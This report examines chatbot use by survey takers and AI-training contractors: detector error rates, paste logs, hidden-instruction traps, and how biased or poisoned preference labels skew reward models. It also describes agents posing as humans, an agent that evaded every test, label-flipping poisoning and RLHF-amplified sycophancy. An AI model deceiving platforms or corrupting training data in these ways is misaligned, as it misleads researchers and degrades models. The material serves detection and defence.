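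To reduce false positives, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tested 211 people in person for *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 tests and kept the five that almost all of these people passed and many AI agents failed. One examined typing patterns, and another hid an instruction in transparent text that only a machine would read.

| Source | Respondents | Failed the typing test | Failed at least one of five tests |
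|---|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

Prolific's rate of 6.0% isn't significantly different from the rate among people tested in person. The higher figures can include people at home who failed because they pasted in an answer or looked it up, so these figures aren't a count of bots. The tests may also miss people who ask a chatbot for help and type the answer themselves.

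Mechanical Turk does by far the worst in both studies, and Prolific does fairly well. A rate measured on one platform is therefore a poor guide to another, even for similar surveys. Suspicious data also doesn't always come from AI. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* quotes Litman, a researcher who found that apparent bots were often people in other countries who knew little English and filled in surveys for money. He also found Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk identities for sale, a trade much like the one in Outlier accounts.

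### From Prolific to Outlier and Mercor

Nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement for Outlier, Mercor or Surge. Their contractors could use chatbots either more or less than people on Prolific do.

The main reason to expect more chatbot use among contractors than among survey-takers is that it saves contractors more time. Clicking a point on a rating scale takes a couple of seconds, so a survey-taker who asks ChatGPT first may well lose time. People on Prolific used it on only 1% of submissions even though they were almost certain to be paid, perhaps because they had little to gain rather than because they were honest. A contractor who has to write a rubric or explain a proof could save an hour. In the study by Sehgal and colleagues, AI assistance was more likely on longer and better-paid tasks, and among people who used ChatGPT more in general. Contractors who talk to models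 for a living are probably heavy users.

Counting submissions can also understate chatbot use in longer tasks. Suppose someone completes 99 five-minute surveys honestly and has a chatbot do one hour-long writing task. Only 1% of the submissions are AI-assisted, but they represent 11% of the working time. An AI laboratory may be buying only the hour-long tasks, in which case all the work it gets from this person is AI-assisted.

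Higher pay could also make full automation profitable. An expert who knew all the tests that Zhang and colleagues used, and could practise on the survey, built an agent that they never caught. It took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to run, so it would lose money on a survey that pays $1. On an account that pays $35 an hour, it would earn about $13 in that time. Somebody would still have to pass the face scans, and the agent's work would have to satisfy a reviewer.

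On the other hand, contractors have more to lose. Mercor removes people from a project for behaviour that cost almost nobody on Prolific any money. Both Mercor and Outlier have colleagues review the work, and some Outlier projects record the screen. Chatbots may also be less useful to contractors whose task is to write something that a leading model gets wrong, though the retail specialist still had chatbots design her question.

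The rate probably also varies a lot between projects at the same company. A quick comparison of two answers resembles a Prolific survey, while a written explanation is closer to the summarising task on Mechanical Turk. Chatbots probably contribute to more than 1% of the written work, because they save much more time there. But the 2023 figure of 33% to 46% isn't a good estimate either, because it comes from 46 summaries that chatbots could easily write, submitted by workers who had little to lose.

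Independent researchers could narrow the range by repeating the method used on Prolific. They would ask contractors to donate their work records and their chat histories, ideally from several chatbots, and match the times of the chats to the times of the work. European contractors could get their work records by requesting their data from the platform, if the platform answered. Contractors would also need protection, because they could lose their accounts over a donated history, and the chats might contain a client's confidential material.

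A platform could produce a better figure more easily by choosing 1,000 submissions at random from a project, having independent reviewers examine them along with the session records, and publishing the result. If the true rate were 1%, the estimate would usually be within about 0.6 percentage points of it, and if it were 10%, within about two points. That is precise enough to distinguish the two rates, provided that the reviewers can recognise AI-assisted work. To estimate how often the reviewers misjudge submissions, the platform could have some contractors do the same tasks in an office without a chatbot, as Zhang and colleagues did with survey-takers, and have others use one openly. It would also have to count gibberish, wrong answers and chatbot-written text separately, because Scale's definition of spam did not distinguish between them.

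## Can AI-written answers be caught without punishing honest workers?

Auditing a sample of submissions, or suspending a contractor over one of them, requires a reliable way to recognise chatbot-written text. Detectors have improved greatly since 2023, and the best now rarely flag long English passages written by people. They are less reliable on the short or edited answers that contractors often submit, and even a low error rate can produce many false accusations.

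### When most flags are wrong

Suppose a platform runs a detector on 10,000 answers, and the detector catches 90% of AI-assisted answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If 1% of the answers are AI-assisted, as Sehgal and colleagues found on Prolific, it flags 90 AI-assisted answers and 99 honest ones. If 30% are AI-assisted, it flags 2,700 AI-assisted answers and 70 honest ones.

If each flag led to an automatic suspension, more than half of the suspensions would be mistakes in the first case, but fewer than 3% in the second. The platform could tell roughly which case it was in from the total number of flags, 189 or 2,770, but only if it knew the detector's error rates on its own contractors' work.

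In the first case, a detector that caught every cheat would still produce 99 wrong flags alongside 100 correct ones. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.02% would instead leave 90 correct flags and about 2 wrong ones. A platform that wants to suspend people automatically should therefore care much more about false positives than about missed cheats. Scale's leaked lists labelled some workers "mistakenly banned", which suggests that wrongful suspensions do happen.

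The platform could also have a person look at each flag before anyone loses an account. At the $12.50 per review assumed earlier, checking all 189 flags would cost about $2,360, or 24 cents per submission.

### Text classifiers

Developers of commercial detectors usually train a model on many examples to tell human and AI-written texts apart, then choose the score at which a text counts as AI-written. Many free detectors instead measure how predictable the words are, because chatbots tend to choose more predictable words than people do.

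Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human-written passages, and Originality.ai flagged 19, 16 of them fiction. Each detector missed at most 1% of the passages that a model wrote from a short prompt. They missed 10% to 18% of the passages in which the model imitated a particular author's style, and about a quarter or more of the scientific passages among those.

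Zero errors in 495 passages doesn't rule out a small error rate. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.6% of human texts would still get that result about once in 20 tests. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, with 9,687 human texts in English. A newer version of Pangram flagged none of them. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model that the researchers asked to judge each text, flagged one. Both caught 97% of fully AI-written texts. One of the researchers works for Pangram.

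General-purpose models used to be poor at detecting AI-written text. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (Zhang, Katoh and Pei, 2025) tested four OpenAI models on survey answers from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly flagged 6% of them as AI-written on average, and GPT-4 flagged 42%. Newer models are clearly better, but this comparison somewhat overstates the improvement because the survey answers averaged about 30 words, while the texts in the 2026 test averaged 751.

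Short answers give a detector less text to analyze. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared commercial and free detectors on texts of different lengths. The commercial detectors were less accurate on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth's *Digital inkpot*, although The Decoder reports that Pangram's error rates generally stayed below 1% even on short texts. A contractor who writes one sentence explaining why one answer is better than another may therefore be more likely to be wrongly flagged than a detector's overall error rate suggests.

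Detectors also have trouble with mixed authorship. Desai and colleagues found that, in a smaller sample, leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google caught only 77% to 81% of texts in which a chatbot had written up or polished a person's ideas. Some of these misses are hard to call mistakes, since one dataset included edits that typically changed only 2% of the words.

The opposite case, which matters more for rubrics, is that a contractor can take all the criteria from a chatbot and write them out in their own words, without contributing any expertise. When people had written stories from a model's ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the source of the ideas 98% of the time, but Gemini 4 Argon only 30%. A rubric has less plot and structure to examine than a story, so even the 98% rate may not carry over.

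### Why old scores expire

A detector learns the writing patterns of the models in its training data, and new models write differently. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) measured how much this affects detection in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They had 23 versions of language models rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts published before ChatGPT, trained detectors on the rewrites, and set each detector to flag 1% of human-written abstracts.

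Detectors trained on a company's earlier models usually worked on its next one, but sometimes they failed almost completely. Those trained on Meta's older models caught 99.2% of the rewrites by Llama 4 but only 3.8% of those by its successor, Muse-Glimmer. The biggest failures came where a new model's vocabulary differed most from that of earlier ones. Detectors trained on OpenAI's latest models also failed on an older one, catching almost none of GPT-4's rewrites.

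A platform could run all 23 detectors and flag any text that at least one of them flags. This approach caught nearly every rewrite, but it also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. In the earlier example with 1% prevalence, that rate would produce about 1,180 false accusations and at most 100 correct ones. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

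Nakajima and Mizuno also tested the version of Pangram that Epoch AI had used. It wrongly flagged 1 of 5,000 human abstracts, but it missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. In Epoch AI's test, it had missed none of the passages written from plain prompts. The two tests used different models, and Epoch AI's passages were written from scratch, whereas a rewrite may keep more of the human abstract's character. Pangram retired that version in September 2026.

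Developers can usually fix such failures by retraining the detector. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) found that the detector Pangram flagged only 34% of abstracts written by GPT-5.4 when OpenAI released the model in March 2026, but did much better later. Human writing also changes, and the same paper found that detectors trained on human texts from 2010 increasingly mistook later human writing for AI. An honest contractor could therefore pass a check one year and fail it the next without writing any differently from their colleagues.

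### Writers who learned English later

Detectors that measure predictability are likely to treat plain vocabulary and simple grammar as signs of a chatbot. In 2023, researchers tested seven popular detectors on essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the TOEFL essays but almost no essays by American eighth-graders, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). They flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT had enriched the vocabulary.

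In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. They used 135,389 documents from an editing company, all by non-native writers and each paired with a professional editor's corrected version. On documents from before ChatGPT, 13 free detectors' false positive rates ranged from 0.0% to 100.0%. Human editing raised one detector's rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%.

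The most extreme rates arose partly because the researchers applied the same cut-off score to every detector, which careful users would adjust. The effect of editing is harder to dismiss, because the author and the content stayed the same. A contractor who pays a proofreader or uses an ordinary grammar checker may change their detector score without using a chatbot.

Park and colleagues didn't test commercial detectors, and the large test by Desai and colleagues doesn't report a separate false positive rate for non-native writers. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, reported after the 2023 study that its detector wrongly flagged non-native writers significantly more often only in texts under its recommended minimum of 300 words. Many contractors' answers are shorter than that. The same paper mentions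 anecdotal evidence that both people and detectors mistake some autistic people's writing for a chatbot's.

A platform with contractors in Kenya, India and Italy could run its own detector on answers that people in each country had written under supervision, and measure how often it wrongly flags them as AI-written.

### Pasting, typing and hidden instructions

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, collected browser logs from 250 people who took a survey about drones and privacy. Nearly a third copied or pasted something, so the researchers looked for more specific patterns. They flagged people who copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, and people who pasted text as many times as there were open-ended questions. They also flagged anyone who admitted using AI.

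These rules can still flag honest people and miss those who used AI. They flagged 11 people whose answers two human readers judged genuine, and did not flag 6 whom the readers suspected. The study had no confirmed cases, so it can't show whether the rules or the readers were right.

Fast completion was a poor sign of AI use. The people flagged for using AI spent a median of ten minutes on the survey, compared with six for everyone else, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. A platform that checks only for suspiciously fast work could miss them.

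Zhang, Walatka and colleagues found that checking typing rhythm produced no false flags when they tested people in person. But dictation software can insert a whole sentence at once, so a platform that relies on typing logs should let people who need such tools declare them in advance.

A web page can contain a hidden instruction, such as white text on a white background that tells the reader to mention a certain word. A person won't see it, but a program that reads the page's code may follow it. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 16 participants (1.6%) used the planted word "hazelnut". Only two of them had also scored poorly on Google's automated bot check. Other participants passed every check but gave identical nonsensical answers. Hidden instructions rarely threaten honest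 workers, except for blind people whose screen readers may read the text aloud.

Some of the same researchers later ran nine automated agents through a survey 40 times each in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026). Three agents used free models on the researchers' own computer and cost only electricity once the hardware was in place. The others cost between 4 cents and $1.81 per survey, much less than the $6.23 agent that beat Zhang, Walatka and colleagues' tests.

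Each of the nine agents failed at least one check, but no check caught them all. One hidden instruction caught some agents on every run and others on none, as did paste logs. The agents differed from 3,242 people on Prolific much more in their written answers than in their timing or ratings, which is a good reason to ask for some written work. But the researchers compared the agents with the average human answer, so their result doesn't show how many honest people a detector based on this difference would flag.

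### Comparing answers with a chatbot's

A platform can also ask several models to do a task in advance and look for submissions that closely resemble the models' answers. Zhang, Katoh and Pei used software to compare the meaning of participants' survey answers with that of 20 model answers to each question. At the strictest setting, with simple prompts, the method wrongly flagged 1 of 643 answers from 2021. But it flagged only 2.1% of answers from 2023 and 2024, most of them from Mechanical Turk, so it probably missed a lot of chatbot use.

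At the loosest setting, the method flagged 11.0% of the old answers and 9.7% of the new ones, so it was mostly catching people who had given obvious answers. The same would happen with a mathematics problem that has one standard solution, since every competent contractor's answer would resemble the chatbot's.

Multiple-choice answers contain no prose, so a single answer gives almost no evidence of whether a person or a chatbot chose it. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores each worker over many questions, measuring whether the worker agrees with other people in ways that a chatbot's answers can't explain.

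Suppose a chatbot chooses answer A in each of 100 comparisons. Two careful contractors each choose B in 20 of them, including 15 where both do, so they agree on 90 of the 100. If their answers were paired at random, they would agree only 68% of the time. Their score is the difference, 22 points. A contractor who copies the chatbot always chooses A and agrees with a careful colleague 80% of the time, but random pairing also gives 80%, so the copier scores zero.

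The researchers tested the method on real datasets in which they replaced some workers with simulated cheats. On 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, a randomly chosen real worker scored higher than a randomly chosen cheat 85% of the time. When workers were scored only by how often they agreed with each other, the figure was 65%. People who copy the same chatbot gain little under the method by agreeing with one another. The method also needs no information about the worker's computer.

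An 85% chance of ranking two people correctly is far too low for automatic suspension. Some real workers scored below the average cheat, perhaps because they had also cheated or had received harder questions. An honest person whose taste matches the chatbot's would also score close to zero. The platform also has to guess which chatbot people are using, and the experiments used models as old as GPT-4.

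### One worker, many tasks

Checks that are weak on one answer can become stronger over a contractor's whole record, but they can also become more likely to flag an honest contractor at least once. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that false positive rates were higher per applicant than per essay, because each applicant had submitted several essays. If a check has a 1% false positive rate per task and errors are independent, a contractor who honestly completes 200 tasks has an 87% chance of at least one false flag. At a rate of 0.02%, the chance is 4%.

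A platform could instead wait for repeated flags before acting. If it acts only after eight flags in 200 tasks, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly catch about one honest worker in a thousand. Someone who used a chatbot on 20 of the tasks would collect about 20 flags. This approach also suits Prolific, where a few heavy users accounted for most of the AI-assisted submissions.

A detector's errors probably aren't independent, because people keep their writing style from one task to the next. If a detector flags 10% of everything a particular non-native speaker writes, that person will also collect about 20 flags in 200 honest tasks. The platform can't tell the two contractors apart by collecting more flags from the same detector, so it needs evidence that doesn't depend on style, such as a paste log or a conversation about the work.

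### Asking people not to cheat

Preventing chatbot use avoids some of these problems, since nobody has to be accused. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro et al., 2023; journal version 2025) tested several ways of doing this on Prolific. In the study, 720 workers, divided into nine groups, were asked to summarise medical abstracts. Some groups got an indirect request for human work or a direct request not to use AI. Some saw the abstract as an image or couldn't copy and paste. A classifier then estimated how much of each group's work came from a chatbot.

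| Request | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

With about 80 people in each group, the smaller differences could be due to chance. But a direct request combined with either obstacle cut estimated chatbot use by more than 40%. The image would probably deter fewer people today, because chatbots can now read screenshots.

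Asking people afterwards whether they had used a chatbot worked badly. Only 11 of 31 workers admitted it, though all 31 had almost certainly used one, judging by their impossibly fast finishes or text pasted in from ChatGPT's interface. Among summaries classified as human-written, those from workers who had been directly asked not to use a chatbot kept 6.2% fewer of the important keywords. Perhaps some people who would otherwise have used a chatbot wrote poorer summaries on their own.

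Xu and Malkin tested similar measures in July and August 2025, with 150 people on Prolific and 100 on Mechanical Turk. On Prolific, they flagged 8% of people who took the ordinary five-minute survey and 2% of those who took a ten-minute version. They flagged none of the 50 people asked not to use AI, four fewer than in the ordinary group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

On Mechanical Turk, the researchers flagged 83.7% of workers in the ordinary survey for suspected chatbot use. When they blocked copying and pasting for another group, they still suspected at least 27.5%, though they had to judge this group by other evidence. Blocking also didn't ensure that workers did the task properly, as 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies.

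Asking for human answers also deterred some commercial agents. In February 2026 the researchers told three of them to complete the survey. Gemini's agent refused every time. When the survey asked for human answers, Claude's agent refused all 30 times, and Perplexity's completed it 7 times out of 30. A platform loses almost nothing by stating its rule clearly at the start of each task. But it shouldn't expect much from that alone, since the agents that Rilla and Nussberger's team told to pose as human rarely disclosed what they were.

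### What each check costs the worker

The checks differ a great deal in how much of a contractor's life they expose.

| Check | What the platform collects | What it catches best | Main risk to honest workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | The answer | Long text straight from a chatbot | False flags for unusual or edited English |
| Comparison with peers and a chatbot | Answers to many tasks | Habitual copying on multiple-choice tasks | Low scores for people who agree with the chatbot |
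| Hidden instructions | The answer | Some automated agents | False flags for screen-reader users |
| Paste and typing logs | Activity on the task page | Pasted answers | False flags for people who draft elsewhere or dictate |
| Screen recording | Everything on the screen | A chatbot on the same computer | Exposure of private material |
| Live session | Video or voice for a fixed time | Most chatbot use and many borrowed accounts | Fixed hours and a camera at home |

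Even a text classifier can intrude on privacy. Desai and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine learning conference. Contractors who have published little probably can't be identified this way, but a well-known professor working under a code name may be.

Screen recording exposes far more about workers than the other software checks do, and Xu and Malkin call it a last resort. They also suggest the locked-down browsers that some universities use for exams, which block other programs while the task is open. Such a browser can stop someone from switching to a chatbot without needing to record private messages, though it can't stop them from using a phone.

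Live supervision is the most reliable option, according to Rilla, Werner and colleagues, but it takes a lot of staff time. If one supervisor on $25 an hour could watch ten contractors, each hour of work would cost $2.50 more. That adds 17% to the cost of a generalist on $15 an hour, but less than 2% to that of a poet on $150. Contractors would also lose much of the flexibility that attracts them to the work. A platform could limit this by supervising one session in twenty and looking more closely at people whose unsupervised work is much better than their supervised work.

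A platform can also choose its workers more carefully and then monitor them less. The gap between Prolific and Mechanical Turk suggests that the choice of workers matters more than any deterrent in these experiments. Past approval is not a sufficient basis for choosing workers, however, because Xu and Malkin required an approval rate above 98% on both platforms. A client would learn more from references, a live interview and a few supervised tasks, but these would also make it harder for newcomers without professional contacts to get work.

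For some tasks, the easiest solution may be to allow chatbots. Veselovsky and colleagues warn against treating all AI use as cheating, since some studies may benefit from it. But a rule that lets workers use a chatbot only to polish their own answers is hard to enforce from the finished text. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) makes this argument about academic reviewers, and detectors have the same difficulty with lightly edited text.

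A platform could instead build a chatbot into the task page and save the conversation. A reviewer could then see whether the contractor asked the chatbot to fix a rubric's grammar or to invent its criteria, without seeing anything else on the contractor's computer. Some people would still use another chatbot in secret, but those who only wanted help with their English would no longer have to hide it. This wouldn't work for preference ratings, which people have to give before they see a chatbot's opinion.

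## What does AI-written or careless feedback do to a model?

How much bad answers harm a model depends largely on whether they are wrong in the same way. The mistakes from random clicking vary and tend to cancel out, but contractors who ask the same chatbot repeat its mistakes, and a reward model learns these as if people had agreed on them.

### How choices become scores

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that it gives each answer a hidden score, its reward, and assumes that only the difference between two rewards affects which answer people choose:

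P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

This curve is called the logistic function. If the rewards are equal, people choose each answer half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, they choose A 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, they choose A 88% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For one pair with many labels, the learned gap is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of labels that favour A. If 80% of the labels favour A, the gap is about 1.39.

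### Random clicks and a shared bias

Suppose 80% of careful raters prefer A, but a fifth of the labels come from people who click at random. The recorded share for A is then 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74%, and the learned gap shrinks to about 1.05. On average, random clicks can't reverse the reward model's ranking, because a majority mixed with an even split is still a majority. Someone who always picks the answer on the left does the same kind of damage, as long as the platform shuffles the positions.

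Suppose 55% of careful raters prefer answer A to answer B, but a fifth of the labels come from a chatbot that picks A only 20% of the time, perhaps because B is longer and more polished. The share of labels favoring A is then 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 20% = 48%, so the reward model ranks B first.

| Source of the bad fifth | Careful raters who choose A | Recorded share for A | Gap from careful raters alone | Learned gap |
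|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random clicks | 80% | 74% | 1.39 | 1.05 |
| A biased chatbot | 55% | 48% | 0.20 | −0.08 |

When some clicks are random, more data makes the order more certain, though it doesn't restore the original gap. On a close question, if a fifth of the labels are random, a lab needs about 56% more labels to be as sure of the order as it would be with only careful raters. With the biased chatbot, more data makes the lab surer of the wrong answer. After 100 labels the majority favours B a little over 60% of the time, and after 10,000 it almost always does. Labs often collect only one label per pair, but the same thing happens across a dataset, because the reward model learns from what similar pairs have in common.

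A lab that knows how many labels are random can also correct for them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version of this correction for training directly on preferences. If a fifth of the labels are random, half of those will be right by chance, so the effect is the same as reversing 10% of all labels. The corrected share is (74% − 10%) / (1 − 20%), which is the original 80%. In the chatbot example, the same correction turns 48% into 47.5%, which makes the error slightly worse. Even honest errors don't occur at a steady rate. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) notes that longer answers are harder to judge and may lead to more mistakes.

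A chatbot can also reverse a preference more easily when people are closely divided. Suppose most people prefer A but the chatbot always picks B. If the chatbot supplies 1% of the labels, the rate of AI assistance on Prolific, it overturns majorities of up to 50.5%. If it supplies 33%, the lower estimate from Mechanical Turk in 2023, it overturns majorities of up to nearly 75%.

### How training enlarges a small bias

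Even a gap of 0.08 in the wrong direction can matter, because the lab then trains the main model to seek high rewards. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of this step. In that version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards, and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 100%.

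Suppose a model starts out writing answers like A and answers like B equally often. With the gap of 0.08 in favour of B, the trained model writes answers like B 52% of the time if β is 1. The share rises to 69% if β is 10 and 98% if β is 50, even though careful raters slightly preferred A.

Shapira and her colleagues study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs. They prove that training makes a model more sycophantic when, among the answers it already writes, those that agree with the user tend to get higher reward. Such reward gaps were common in their experiments and shifted the model's behaviour in every set-up tested. They attribute the bias to human raters who like agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that raters' state when they judge could also produce a shared bias. Shared bias would therefore remain even if no contractor cheated,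 though contractors who consult the same chatbot are another source of it.

### Swapped labels and a reassuring test score

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured how bad labels affect real reward models. He took HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training pairs, and swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. He then trained two kinds of reward model, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and tested them on 8,552 pairs whose labels he had not changed.

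For the smaller model, the average difference in reward between the preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16.3% of labels were swapped. For the larger model, it halved at about 32.6%. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a similar figure of 22% for a question that divides people 80 to 20. Swapping a label does twice the damage of replacing it with a coin flip, so random clickers would have to supply roughly a third to two thirds of the labels to halve the gap.

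The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher reward. It fell by only 0.9 percentage points when Wu swapped 10% of the labels and by 4.5 points when he swapped 30%. This understates the damage because accuracy counts a narrow lead as a full success, so it can stay high while the gaps between the rewards shrink. With 10% of the labels swapped, the smaller model also ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from its counterpart trained on clean labels, but most of these changes must have cancelled out in the accuracy score.

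Some labels mattered much more than others. Wu again swapped 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the largest difference in reward or those with the smallest. Swapping labels on the clear pairs left the reward signal largely intact, while swapping them on the close pairs nearly destroyed it. Contractors are probably more tempted to ask a chatbot about close pairs than about obvious ones, so chatbot use could do more damage than its share of the dataset suggests.

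Wu also tested whether a damaged reward model picks worse answers. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote up to 64 answers, each reward model picked the one it scored highest, and the clean reward model scored that pick. The clean model's picks improved the score by 0.335. With half the labels swapped, the improvement was practically zero, no better than choosing at random. But the rewards that the damaged models gave their own picks kept rising as the number of answers grew, so a lab that watched only those rewards would have thought selection was working.

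A lab might have less warning than Wu did. His test pairs kept their original labels, but a lab may get its training and test labels from the same contractors. If a chatbot has biased both sets towards B, a reward model that prefers B will score well on the test. Wu could detect even the 10% swap by comparing several damaged models with clean ones, but a lab without a clean dataset can't make that comparison.

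Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of the "clean" labels in his experiments were already wrong, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the figure for the same dataset at 39%. Commercial reward models are usually much larger than his, and he didn't train a chatbot on the damaged rewards. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model with random labels. The model scored 0.80 on a standard benchmark with a quarter of the labels random and 0.72 with three quarters random, where guessing would score 0.50. That suggests larger models tolerate a lot of noise, although a score based on accuracy could hide the kind of loss Wu found.

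### People and chatbots asked about choices they didn't make

In another experiment, Wu asked each of 50 people on Prolific to compare 20 pairs of AI answers. After some choices, a new page showed the chosen answer and asked why the participant had picked it. On four trials per person, the page instead showed the rejected answer, under a heading that said the participant had selected it.

Participants missed 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 people noticed none. In 42 of those cases, they justified their choice with details from the answer they had rejected. One person had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the same person praised a rival answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate. In another 69 cases, people gave reasons that fitted their original choice, and in the other 71 their reasons were too vague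 to match to either answer.

This result undermines a common safeguard. Platforms often ask contractors to write a sentence explaining a choice, but a sensible explanation is weak evidence that the contractor held that preference, even if no chatbot wrote it. The result doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because the participants had already made their choices and an ordinary annotation site would have recorded them correctly. The page also showed only one answer, and some people may have noticed the swap without objecting.

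Wu ran a similar test on fifteen language models to see whether they would make steadier judges. Each model chose between two answers and explained why, and was then calmly told that it had chosen the other one. Nine models almost always corrected the mistake, but the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. When Wu asked for only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still almost always corrected the mistake.

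Mild pressure worked far better. When Wu correctly stated a model's earlier choice but said the other answer was much better and asked it to reconsider, the typical model changed its answer 91% of the time. This figure covers thirteen models because a coding error spoiled the test for two others. Newer models may be harder to sway, but a contractor who asks a chatbot "A is better, isn't it?" may get their own first impression back in more confident prose.

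### When a few people supply most of the bad labels

A few people accounted for most of the chatbot use on Prolific, which should make the damage easier to repair. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) adds a reliability score for each worker to the Bradley-Terry formula. The gap in rewards between two answers is multiplied by this score, which is 1 for a careful worker, 0 for one who clicks at random and −1 for one who deliberately chooses the worse answer. The method estimates the rewards and the reliability scores together, so it doesn't need gold tasks.

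In simulations with workers' reliability spread evenly between −1 and 1, methods that ignored reliability performed poorly even as the number of comparisons rose from 2,000 to 100,000. This is a harsh test, because the good and bad workers cancel each other out on average. On a real dataset, in which people guessed which of two faces was older, the ordinary formula ordered 79.0% of pairs correctly and the new method 79.2%. The dataset's makers had already removed workers who failed gold tasks. The new method's advantage became substantial when the researchers added artificial spammers until they made up 44% of the workforce.

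A lab that uses reliability scores has to be careful about whom it removes. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) found that most annotators' scores fell between 0.5 and 0.8, but some were very low, mainly among people who had labelled too little for a stable estimate. Suspending everyone with a very low score would therefore remove many newcomers. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' consistency varied continuously, with no split between good and bad annotators. Reliability scores, like other comparisons between workers, could also favour people who copy the same chatbot.

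A person's influence also depends on which questions they judge. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) used people's past ratings to choose who would judge which item, without changing anyone's ratings or workload. In one test on the safety of chatbot answers, this raised the share of new answers that the trained model flagged as unsafe from 16% to 72%, but in another the share rose only from 0% to 5%. Someone who uses a chatbot for most of a project's medical questions could greatly affect the model's medical answers even if they supplied only a small part of the dataset.

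### Deliberate sabotage

Most contractors who cheat want to save time and don't care what the model learns, but a saboteur wants to teach it something specific. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that the most realistic saboteur is an annotator who can change only their own labels, not the questions or answers.

Researchers disagree about how much data such an attack needs. *SAFER* (2025) cites experiments in which tampering with well under 1% of the preference data was enough to plant unwanted behaviour. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds false data may need a lot of it. It also cites work in which a small, carefully chosen set of changes misled a model.

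The attacks work because somebody chooses the labels with a goal in mind, often with access to the whole dataset, which no ordinary contractor has. Random clicks on 1% of the labels would only lower an 80% majority to 79.7%, so these results don't show that 1% of careless labels is dangerous. A person who controls many accounts could choose from more tasks, so the trade in accounts matters more here than chatbot use. The contractor who told Cox about deliberately choosing the worst answers was probably less of a threat than a skilled attacker, because a worker who is consistently wrong is fairly easy to identify.

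### Why secret chatbot use matters if labs use AI feedback openly

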